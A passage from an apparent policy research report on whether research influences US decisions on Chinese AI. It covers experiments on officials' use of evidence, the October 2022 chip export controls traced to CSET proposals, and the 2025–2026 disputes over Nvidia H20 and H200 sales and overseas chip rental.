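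The second experiment tested whether evidence changed officials' decisions. At a conference in 2016, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The session covered trials showing that the letters worked. Of the invited mayors, 38% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the towns to ask whether they sent reminders, without knowing which mayors had been invited.

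About 32% of towns in the uninvited group did. Attending the session raised the chance by 10.3 percentage points. Hjort and colleagues couldn't simply compare mayors who came with mayors who stayed away, because those who came may have been keener on reform to begin with. They compared everyone invited with everyone not invited and scaled up the difference to allow for the low attendance:

effect of attending ≈ difference between the groups ÷ share who attended

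Dividing a difference of about 4 points by 0.38 gives roughly 10 points. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% range from about zero to 21.

The mayors may also have responded to something other than the research. Some may not have known that such letters existed, and some might have followed a trusted host's recommendation without seeing any evidence. But mayors' attendance made beliefs about the letters' effect more accurate, even among tax officials who hadn't attended, which suggests that the findings played some part.

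### From tax letters to a nuclear-armed rival

A letter reminding people to pay their taxes is about as easy a reform as a government can adopt. It costs little and annoys few people, and a mayor can order it alone and cancel it the next year. Randomised trials had measured its effect in several countries, and taxpayers don't hide their behaviour from researchers or redesign their economy in response.

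A chip control on China has none of these advantages. Several departments have to agree, companies lose sales, and some of the evidence is secret. China conceals some of its capabilities and responds to what the United States does. Researchers also have no comparison group, because there is only one US government. The Brazilian result shows that lack of information can hold back a policy that leaders would otherwise want, but it can't be used to estimate how often research changes a decision about a nuclear-armed rival.

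### Whether Chinese signals reassure Americans

More relevant evidence comes from *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026), a survey experiment on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and power lines abroad. In December 2022, Lin and Ralston surveyed 255 policymakers from recent administrations, 231 think-tank researchers, 789 academics and 1,931 members of the public. Respondents rated the initiative's threat to American interests from 0 to 6.

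Policymakers rated the threat about a point higher than each of the other groups did. Among policymakers, Republicans rated it about a point higher than Democrats did. People who called themselves security experts were more worried than other respondents, and East Asia experts were less worried. Policymakers may rate the threat higher because they know more about it, or because they are used to pressure to sound hawkish.

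Before giving their ratings, everyone read that China's foreign minister had called concerns about the initiative overstated. Three-quarters, chosen at random, also read one of three reasons: that China was restructuring African countries' debts, that Africa and the United States could both gain, or that China was only doing what American investors did.

The debt message lowered the average rating among think-tank researchers by half a point. The appeal to fairness backfired, raising ratings by about 0.23 points among policymakers and the public. None of the messages seemed to reassure policymakers as a group, although the message about mutual gains lowered ratings by about half a point among Republicans, security experts and East Asia experts.

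The expert groups were divided four ways, so only about 64 policymakers read each version. If individual ratings typically differed from the average by 1.5 points, the margin of error on a comparison between two versions would be about half a point. The data therefore can't rule out that a message noticeably reassured policymakers, and the backlash among them could be due to chance. The backlash among the public is more credible because those groups were much larger.

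Respondents also saw no proof of debt relief, only a minister's claim about it. In Jervis's terms, the claim is a signal, and a verified cancellation would be an index. A Chinese promise about AI might have a similarly modest effect, while a step that outsiders could check might do more. Nobody can tell from answers about African ports how large either effect would be.

### What practitioners think about AI, speed and caution

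The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, surveyed views on AI itself for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). It sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between April and July 2026. About 87% of the respondents had worked for the US government or still did.

About 54% of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7% expected it to reduce the risk, and 27% were unsure. Their top worry about military AI was that it would speed up operations beyond what human commanders could control, and their third was that a rival's AI would erode American technological superiority. Most (61%) wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons.

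Among respondents, 59% named the government's slow response as one of the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats. But when they had to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and only 29% leaned towards speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this slightly skewed toward caution, but only three or four more people leaned towards safety than towards speed.

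The institute recruited through its professional networks, so the sample probably contains too many people who already worry about AI. The project was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. The survey is a useful record of what some well-placed people believed in mid-2026, but it gave them no evidence to consider, so it can't show what would change their minds.

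### A feasible experiment on China's AI

Defence colleges would be a good place to test how officials respond to evidence about Chinese AI, since Friedman obtained very high participation there. Participants would first estimate the chance that, within a year, an official American test will show a Chinese model to be level with the best American one. They would also say whether they support a particular chip control after being told its likely downsides.

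The researchers would then randomly assign the officials to four groups. The first would read that the best Chinese open-weight model trailed by about three months on a general index. The second would read that open models trailed by eight to ten months on private tests. The third would read both figures and an explanation of why they differ, and the fourth would read about something unrelated. Every statement would be true, and everyone would see all of them at the end. The officials would then answer the first two questions again, and once more six months later.

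If the first two groups' forecasts diverged, the choice of measure would be shifting beliefs. The third group would show whether an explanation reduces that effect. After a year, the researchers could score the forecasts to see which evidence had made officials more accurate, as well as which had changed their minds most.

Beliefs would be easier to study than decisions because researchers would need fewer people. Suppose officials' probability estimates typically differ from the average by 25 points. Researchers would then need about 100 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between them. If half of the officials initially support the control, detecting a ten-point change in support would take nearly 400 people in each group, or about 1,600 in all. Friedman surveyed more people than that, but recruiting 1,600 would take several years of classes.

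A think tank could observe real behaviour in Congress by offering a briefing on Chinese AI to a random half of the 435 House offices, and the same briefing to the other half six months later. Before the second round, it could compare how many members from each half had sponsored bills on chip exports or signed letters to the Commerce Department. Staff talk to each other, so some of the research would reach the second half early and make the measured effect too small.

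## From think tank reports to the chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips, and of the machines that make advanced chips, to all of China. Researchers at CSET had proposed several of these measures in 2020 and 2021, and some of those researchers had since gone to work in the White House. The public evidence that research on China's AI influenced policy is better for this decision than for any other. But that evidence consists of documents, dates and job titles, and officials had other reasons to tighten the rules.

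### Why chips looked like a weak point

The case for controls depended on the claims that advanced AI needs huge amounts of compute and that a few American and allied firms control the chips and the tools for making them.

Developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips. CSET's *AI Chips*, published in April 2020, estimated that running the same AI application on older or general-purpose chips costs tens to thousands of times as much as on advanced AI chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training. If those are shares of the growth rate, a hundredfold increase in compute takes about 6.3 times as many chips, each 3.5 times as powerful, running for 4.6 times as long. A developer who can't get better chips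 could make up the missing factor of 3.5 by buying more old ones, but would spend more money and use more electricity. So a chip control makes advanced AI more expensive for a rival, but not impossible.

The evidence for the second claim was stronger. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, reported that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, while China made about 2%. Only the Dutch company ASML made extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. A factory needs dozens of kinds of tool, and losing one kind can stop a production line. Khan and Flynn estimated that joint controls could eventually cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% when weighted by chip quality.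 The estimate assumed that all three countries took part and that China's existing machines gradually wore out.

### What the researchers proposed

Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn worked at CSET, which Open Philanthropy had funded to advise officials on AI. They wanted the three countries to refuse China the more capable lithography machines but keep selling it chips for peaceful commercial use. The sales were meant to keep China dependent on imports, since Chinese companies that could buy foreign chips would have less reason to buy from Chinese factories. As long as China depended on imports, exporters could refuse to supply its army and surveillance agencies.

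*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) compared four possible limits for export controls, based on chip generation. Chipmakers name each generation after a size in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area.

| Refuse tools for chips at or below | Cost of using chips outside the limit, compared with the best | China's projected tool purchases affected, 2021 |
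|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm | Less than 2 times | $0 |

A limit at 28 nm would have handicapped China much more than one at 16 nm, but it would have put another $6.4 billion of sales at risk in a single year. Khan thought either limit would be more sustainable than one at 45 nm, and that a limit at 5 nm would do too little.

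In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made a similar proposal in its final report. Van Gerven reported in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* that the commission wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to deny export licences by default for tools capable of making chips at 16 nm and below. The commission's agreement with CSET is weaker evidence than it looks, because CSET's director, Jason Matheny, was also a commissioner.

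The commission also wanted to formalize the old practice of keeping China's chip industry two generations behind, according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. The White House went further on 16 September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*, Sullivan (2022) rejected the aim of staying only a couple of generations ahead and called for as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies such as advanced chips.

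The law firm Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) describes that speech as a preview of the October rule. Officials had already made part of the decision by then. News came out on 1 September that the government was stopping the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China.

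### What BIS did, and where it departed from the papers

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, written by Gregory Allen days after the announcement, explains which chips BIS restricted. Sellers needed a licence for any chip that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition mattered because data centres link thousands of chips to train a model. Games consoles don't link chips this way, so China could still buy powerful chips for them.

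*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists chipmaking limits for three kinds of chip. The limit for logic chips, which do the calculations, was 16 or 14 nm. BIS also restricted parts that China could use to build its own chipmaking tools, and required Americans to get a licence before helping advanced Chinese factories.

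| | Khan, January 2021 | BIS, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for logic-chip tools | 28 or 16 nm preferred | 16 or 14 nm |
| Licences for Chinese-owned factories | Presume denial | Presume denial |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt them under conditions | Decide case by case |
| AI chips for civilian buyers | Broadly allow | Require a licence and usually deny it |
| Allies | Act together | Act alone at first |
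| Large purchases of cloud computing | Vet and control | No control |

The tool controls follow Khan's paper closely, but the chip controls don't. Khan had warned that broad limits on chip sales could severely and irreparably harm the American industry, because private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips. BIS reduced that risk by covering only the fastest data-centre chips. But it applied the limit to every customer in China, so sales to an online retailer now required the same licence as sales to an army laboratory.

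The October 2022 controls did not cover cloud computing, even though Khan had pointed out that a Chinese firm could rent the chips it wasn't allowed to buy. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* notes that the controls left Chinese AI firms free to train models through cloud providers inside or outside China.

### The researchers who took office

In March 2021, Matheny left CSET for the White House, where he held senior technology posts on the National Security Council staff and in the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He moved to RAND as its head in July 2022, three months before BIS issued the rule.

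Tarun Chhabra co-wrote a February 2020 CSET paper on working with allies. A week before the October 2022 rule, Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, according to the transcript of Brookings' event *Global China* (2022). By 2026, Chhabra was arguing for tighter controls on behalf of Anthropic.

Khan also joined the council's staff, as a director for technology and national security. Ben Buchanan had written CSET's *The AI Triad* (2020), on the roles of compute, data and algorithms. He worked in the White House science office and then at the council, and later became the White House's special adviser on AI. People who knew the chip papers well were therefore close to the decision, but their appointments don't show who proposed which part of the rule or who lost an argument about it.

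CSET also sent BIS a formal comment on the security of chip supply chains, and anyone at the Commerce Department could download CSET's reports.

### How process tracing works

Process tracing, the search for the evidence that each explanation predicts, uses two main tests. A hoop test looks for evidence that is almost certain to exist if an explanation is true, but quite likely to exist anyway. Failing this test counts heavily against an explanation, but an explanation can pass and still be wrong. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would rarely exist unless the explanation were true, so finding it is strong support. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera popularised both terms.

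If CSET's authors carried the idea of the controls into government, the chance that some of them held relevant posts before October 2022 might be 95%. But the chance might be 60% even if their papers made no difference, since presidents hire experts who already agree with them. Finding the authors in office therefore multiplies the odds that they carried the idea in by only about 1.6 (95 ÷ 60). A memo in which Khan proposes the 16 nm limit before anyone else in government mentions it would be stronger evidence. If the chance of such a memo is 40% if they carried the idea in and 2% if they didn't, finding it would multiply the odds by 20.

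The percentages are invented, but they show why a list of job titles is much weaker evidence than one good memo. So far, the public evidence on the 2022 controls is mostly the weaker kind. Several explanations may also be partly right, because the rule had several parts and officials may have had a different reason for each.

### Ideas carried into office

If CSET's authors brought the policy with them, the rule should share details with their papers that officials would probably not have chosen otherwise. The rule and the papers do share details, but few are distinctive.

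The 16 nm limit marks the industry's switch from flat transistors to ones that stand up from the silicon, which need different tools. It also covers the 14 nm production line of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. A Commerce Department engineer who had never read Khan might have chosen the same limit. Making allowances for foreign-owned factories was an equally natural choice, because South Korean and Taiwanese companies had invested heavily in their factories in China.

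The idea of controlling the means of production predates CSET. In 1976 the Bucy Report argued that the United States should worry less about selling the Soviet Union finished products and more about selling it the know-how to make them. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War technology controls and their lessons for controls on China, describes how the Pentagon then drew up a list of critical technologies on that basis. CNAS, another think tank, also recommended controls on chipmaking equipment and its parts in *Rewire*. Officials could have found the general idea without reading CSET's papers, though probably not Khan's detailed comparison of limits and costs.

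The differences between CSET's proposals and the rule are harder to explain this way. Khan wanted to keep civilian chip sales open, avoid unilateral controls and cover cloud computing, and BIS did none of these in October 2022. Perhaps the CSET researchers changed their minds in government after seeing classified evidence, or other officials overruled them.

The statement of reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) refers to an intelligence assessment and several of the agency's earlier rules, but not to any think-tank report. This is only weak evidence against CSET's influence, because agencies seldom explain where they first came across an idea.

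### A trend that was already under way

A second possibility is that the government was going to tighten the controls anyway. The strongest evidence is that several important steps came before CSET's chip papers. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. In May 2019 the Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List. That year the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China, a decision that Khan and Flynn praised in 2020 as a good start.

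The legal method also came from the Huawei case. In 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule, which applies American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology. The extension required factories anywhere in the world to get a licence to make chips for Huawei with American equipment. Khan cited the compliance of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, as evidence that this approach worked. In this instance the research drew on existing policy, and in 2022 BIS used the same method against Chinese AI and supercomputing.

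The trend explains the rule's tools better than its scope. The tools were familiar, and BIS said in its press release that the controls built on "prior policies" and "company-specific actions". But the rule was a larger step than the trend would suggest. BIS had been listing Chinese supercomputing organisations a few at a time: four in 2015, five in 2019 and seven in 2021. In 2022 it tightened the limits on 28 organisations already on the list and, for the best chips, also restricted everybody else in China.

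Given the trend, a new administration would probably have taken further action on Chinese chips even without CSET. But the trend doesn't explain why officials switched from restricting organizations one by one to restricting the whole country.

### Kot's thesis about blurred lines

In his Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Brian Kot (2025) offers a reason for that change. He argues that the United States could trade in sensitive technology with China only as long as it believed it could tell civilian buyers from military ones. That belief weakened because military-civil fusion drew private firms into defence work and the Communist Party tightened its hold on business. Controls on particular buyers then came to seem pointless.

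Kot traces this through several decades of policy. After 1989 Washington banned arms sales to China but let most civilian trade continue, and a 2007 rule confirmed that the government would generally approve sales for civilian use. As late as 2020, American firms sold China about $22.6 billion of goods subject to export controls, and 97.9% of these sales needed no licence. Kot also used a language model to sort the official reasons for putting Chinese organisations on the Entity List. The number of organisations listed for helping China's military rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025.

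Kot's explanation fits two facts: officials complained that they couldn't tell buyers apart, and narrow controls failed before broad ones replaced them. BIS wrote in the rule that military-civil fusion made it harder to tell which items were for restricted uses. Allen reports that after the 2015 ban on Xeon sales, China's National University of Defense Technology kept getting the chips through shell companies and went on building leading supercomputers with them. Kot's explanation also accounts for the refusal to sell AI chips even to civilian buyers, which CSET's papers don't explain.

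There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. BIS needed a national security or foreign policy justification for the controls, so it would probably have mentioned military-civil fusion even if officials mainly wanted to slow China's technology industry. China had also made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, seven years before the rule, so the strategy doesn't easily explain the timing. And officials kept adding firms to the Entity List after October 2022, so they hadn't given up on naming individual firms.

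Kot quotes two export control experts, Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, who thought the government now saw China's ability to make advanced chips as a risk "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". Kot takes this as support for his argument, but it may be evidence against it. If officials feared the capability itself, they would have wanted to restrict it even if they could have identified every military buyer. That motive is closer to Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead.

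Kot acknowledges a more basic problem, which is that growing fear of China could have led officials both to tighten controls and to see every Chinese company as an arm of the state. To separate the effect of that fear from the effect of how officials saw Chinese companies, a researcher would need two periods in which Washington was equally hostile to China but the line between civilian and military firms was clearer in one. Such periods may not exist. In the 1980s the United States sold China torpedoes and artillery radar because both countries opposed the Soviet Union, so it hardly mattered whether a buyer was civilian.

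### What the closed files could settle

On the public evidence, the research probably shaped how the government restricted China's chip industry more than whether it did. CSET's papers best explain the detailed plan for chipmaking tools. The Huawei precedent best explains the legal method, and it made some tightening likely. The difficulty of telling civilian buyers from military ones, or a general fear of China's progress, better explains why BIS stopped exempting civilian customers.

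The documents that could confirm or overturn that judgement are in government files. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request most of the Biden White House's papers from January 2030. A president can keep some kinds of advice closed for up to 12 years after leaving office, and classified papers may stay closed longer.

The most useful document would be the first options paper on country-wide controls. The case for CSET's influence would be much stronger if Chhabra's office wrote that paper and used Khan's table of limits, but weaker if Commerce or the Pentagon had drafted the same plan before 2021. Comments from other departments would show who wanted to include civilian buyers, and intelligence reports might show whether new evidence of diversion to the army changed anyone's mind. Even complete files would leave out conversations, and former officials who describe them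 from memory may exaggerate their own part.

### Bringing in Japan and the Netherlands

Khan had warned that if the United States acted alone, customers would buy from foreign competitors. To win over allies, he suggested that Washington restrict American toolmakers as well as asking for limits on Dutch and Japanese ones, and match firms' lost profits with research funding. BIS issued the rule before allies acted, after what it described as briefing and consulting them. It promised to replace the unilateral chip controls if an international group adopted controls of its own.

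The United States had no suitable group through which to coordinate the controls with its allies. During the Cold War, it had worked with Japan and most NATO members through CoCom, an informal committee that agreed on lists of technology to withhold from the Soviet bloc. CoCom ended in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and lets each make its own licensing decisions. American officials therefore negotiated directly with the Dutch and Japanese governments, and they reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan announced its controls that May and the Netherlands in June, according to IAPS's *Introduction to AI Chip Making in China*.

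CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once. In 2022 and 2023, by contrast, Chinese firms had seven or eight months' warning, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that they used the time to stockpile lithography machines, chemicals and other supplies.

Even CoCom had trouble holding its members together, though they had a common enemy and little trade at stake. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of their total trade, while China is the largest trading partner of both Germany and Japan. In the 1970s CoCom's members requested thousands of exceptions a year. Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped it build quieter submarines, after Toshiba learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years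 in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

The Dutch and Japanese controls also left out much of what CSET had recommended. Khan had prioritized two types of lithography machine, EUV and the older immersion type, which Dutch and Japanese companies make. The Netherlands kept EUV machines out of China, but the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that ASML went on selling China large numbers of other lithography systems. Ball (2025) told a House panel in November of that year that the American rules for domestic toolmakers were sound and that the main failure was in getting allies to match them, with immersion machines perhaps the best example. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes immersion machines, which SMIC and Huawei were using to make advanced chips, as a critical gap left by the 2022 controls. Washington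 had quickly adopted the parts of the plan it could carry out alone, but five years after Khan's paper it was still arguing with its allies about immersion machines.

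## US decisions on chips and Chinese models in 2025 and 2026

Between January 2025 and November 2026 the US government tightened or loosened its policy on AI chips for China at least six times. Officials and their critics drew on much the same research about Huawei's chips and Chinese models. They reached opposite conclusions because they chose different measures and made different guesses about how China would respond to an American offer.

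| Date | Decision | Official estimate of China |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule | None in BIS's summary of the rule |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration bars Nvidia's H20 chip | Commerce gave a figure for Huawei's output two months later |
| May 2025 | It stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule | None; officials objected to the rule's complexity |
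| July 2025 | It allows the H20 | Commerce's figure was a month old |
| December 2025 | It allows the more powerful H200 | The White House had reportedly judged Huawei's best system equal to Nvidia's |
| November 2026 | It limits Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad | None in BIS's announcement |

### The Diffusion Rule and the gap it left

The AI Diffusion Rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different tiers of countries, as Morrison Foerster explains. BIS also used the rule to control exports of the weights of some advanced closed models. Exporters had 120 days to comply, and in May 2025, as that period ran out, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

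Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, explained the decision to a House subcommittee on 12 June. According to a summary of the hearing by Nimitz Tech (2025), he said the rule was too complex, set arbitrary limits on each country's computing power, and caused diplomatic problems. None of these objections depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

*AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee, described a side effect of dropping the rule. David Feith, now at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, once held the same National Security Council post as Chhabra. Since 2022 the United States had barred sales of the best chips to Chinese firms at home and abroad, and the Biden administration had folded that ban into the Diffusion Rule. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule without replacing it, Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore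 could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Trump had said China couldn't have. BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence.

### The H20 and the count of Huawei's chips

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, for the Chinese market. Its fast memory still makes it useful for running trained models on a large scale. The administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it in July.

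At the June hearing, between those two decisions, Kessler gave the official estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and that most would go to customers in China. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he was answering lawmakers who feared China was gaining ground. He also warned them against "a false sense of security", saying China was catching up quickly. Two days earlier David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said China was only three to six months behind in AI, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*.

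The testimony came too late to explain the H20 ban, although officials may have known the figure in April. It could have informed the later reversal, but it is a poor argument for lifting the ban, because if Huawei could supply only 200,000 chips, H20 sales would relieve a shortage that the controls had helped to create.

Trade talks may explain the reversal better. Kessler had attended negotiations with China in London, and when a member of Congress asked whether export controls were being negotiated there, he answered that BIS bases them only on national security and foreign policy. The administration's later conduct makes that hard to accept. After Beijing threatened retaliation, the administration suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year, to 9 November 2026, as part of a trade agreement. The rule would have extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed firm.

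Other estimates of Huawei's 2025 output were higher than Kessler's. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory.

### The assessment behind the H200 decision

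President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The main evidence for his reasoning is Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), published the next day. It relies on one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations, who said Trump had concluded that the sale carried less risk because Huawei already offered comparable systems.

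According to the longer text of Bloomberg's report, officials found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. They considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market. They thought that selling the H200 while keeping newer chips for American buyers would leave the United States 18 months ahead.

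If that account is right, an estimate of China's capability helped cause the decision. But an official could have given a reporter the same account to defend the decision afterwards. Trump had met Jensen Huang privately a few days earlier, and Huang had lobbied for months for permission to sell. Tom's Hardware also carried the story, but its report drew on Bloomberg's, so it isn't independent confirmation.

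BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. The rule capped Nvidia's H200 shipments to China at half the number it had shipped to US customers, and required an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment. BIS's explanation in the Federal Register (2026) refers to American technological superiority but gives no estimate of Huawei's output. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had asked Commerce to brief him by 15 January on the evidence behind the decision.

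### One comparison, two conclusions

In a 2025 letter for the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar accepted that Huawei's CloudMatrix beats Nvidia's NVL72, but objected that it needs more than five times as many chips to do so (384 against 72). Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two companies' published plans and also found the best American chip about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. The White House and its critics therefore roughly agreed about the hardware, but officials compared whole systems, while the critics compared single chips and total output.

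A system comparison helps a Chinese company that has the money and electricity for a CloudMatrix judge whether it can manage without Nvidia, but it doesn't show how many companies can get one. McGuire calculated that, even on very generous assumptions, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable systems.

If Huawei did make three million 910Cs in 2026, each with a fifth of the computing power of an Nvidia chip, they would match about 600,000 Nvidia chips. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips that year, so Huawei's output would provide about 9% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Huawei could be a serious competitor inside China even if the country remained very short of compute.

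The jump from 200,000 chips in one year to a few million in the next also needs an explanation. Officials may have counted dies, which Huawei had in abundance, and assumed it would find the memory to finish them. Or they may have treated a stockpile as a production rate. TSMC had made nearly three million dies for a Huawei shell company, and in October 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that the 910C's critical parts came from Taiwan and South Korea. Huawei couldn't replenish that stock once it was used up.

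An outside forecast also suggests that the White House figure was too high. Feith cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which expected Huawei's 2026 output to equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, which would make the forecast equivalent to roughly 300,000 to 1.3 million Huawei chips.

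### Would sales keep China dependent or close the gap?

Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will write their software for those chips and give Huawei less business. Khan and Flynn made a version of this argument at CSET in 2020, when they supported continued chip sales to China for civilian use but wanted to deny it the machines to make its own chips. Feith says that China still buys enormous quantities of those machines from American, Japanese and Dutch firms, which makes lasting dependence on American chips less likely.

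Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* reports that people in the White House thought the controls had more or less failed, and cites what DeepSeek and Alibaba had produced despite them. Feith, however, takes public complaints by those companies' executives about a shortage of chips as a sign that the controls are working.

The strongest argument against sales is about quantity. McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of computing power that it could not produce itself in a single year until 2028 or 2029. If four Chinese companies split the chips, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's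 *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

The effect of selling H200s to China depends on whether they replace Huawei chips or add to them. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C has about 60% of the performance of an Nvidia H100, which is similar to the H200 but has slower memory. So 600,000 H200s are equivalent to roughly a million 910Cs. If Huawei has a million chips to spare, Chinese companies might buy the H200s instead, which would leave China's total compute unchanged and lose Huawei a million sales. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, the H200s add fully to China's total compute and Huawei loses no sales.

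The estimate of Huawei's output therefore mattered, because "a few million" chips would make replacement plausible, while 200,000 would make it very unlikely. The evidence from late 2025 pointed to a shortage. Moolenaar cited press reports that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's production in Huawei's favour and that DeepSeek was training on smuggled Nvidia chips.

Opponents of the controls also argue that they push China to build its own chip industry. Feith replies that China came to dominate batteries, solar panels and drones without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance is older than the chip rules. That shows China didn't need controls as a motive, but they may still have affected how fast Chinese chipmakers found customers and money.

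Both sides of the debate over chip controls have money at stake. According to McGuire, China supplied 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. CFR, McGuire's think tank, reported that Trump said the US government would take 25% of the revenue from sales to China. Tighter controls help AI developers such as Anthropic, as well as American cloud companies, which face little competition abroad from Chinese ones. McGuire and Feith don't sell anything, but both worked on this policy in government and have professional reasons to want the controls to succeed.

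### Few of the chips arrived

The administration had also guessed at China's intentions, and that guess was the first to go wrong. Trump said Xi had responded positively to the idea of H200 sales. Four days after the announcement, Sacks, who had backed the sales, said "They're rejecting our chips" and was unsure the strategy would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

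McGuire had said China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, but the H200's first year doesn't fit that explanation very well. By July 2026 Commerce had approved about $10 billion in licences, but Kessler told Congress that only a very small number of chips had shipped, according to Legis1, a congressional news service. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing let in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent that August.

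Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. With so few chips in use, the predictions of dependence and of a rapid catch-up haven't been fairly tested.

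Commerce officials seem to have wanted the sales to go ahead anyway. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve the exports faster. Such pressure is hard to reconcile with a policy that depended on careful case-by-case review.

### The rule on overseas rental

On 16 November 2026 BIS released its rule on remote access. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. That equals about 570 chips at the performance ceiling BIS set in January for H200-class sales. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

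Officials had plenty of research on this loophole. Khan had recommended vetting large purchases of cloud computing in January 2021. The Biden administration had issued a restriction in its last days, and the House had passed a bill on remote access. In June 2026, Feith told senators that people had acknowledged the loophole for years but no one had closed it.

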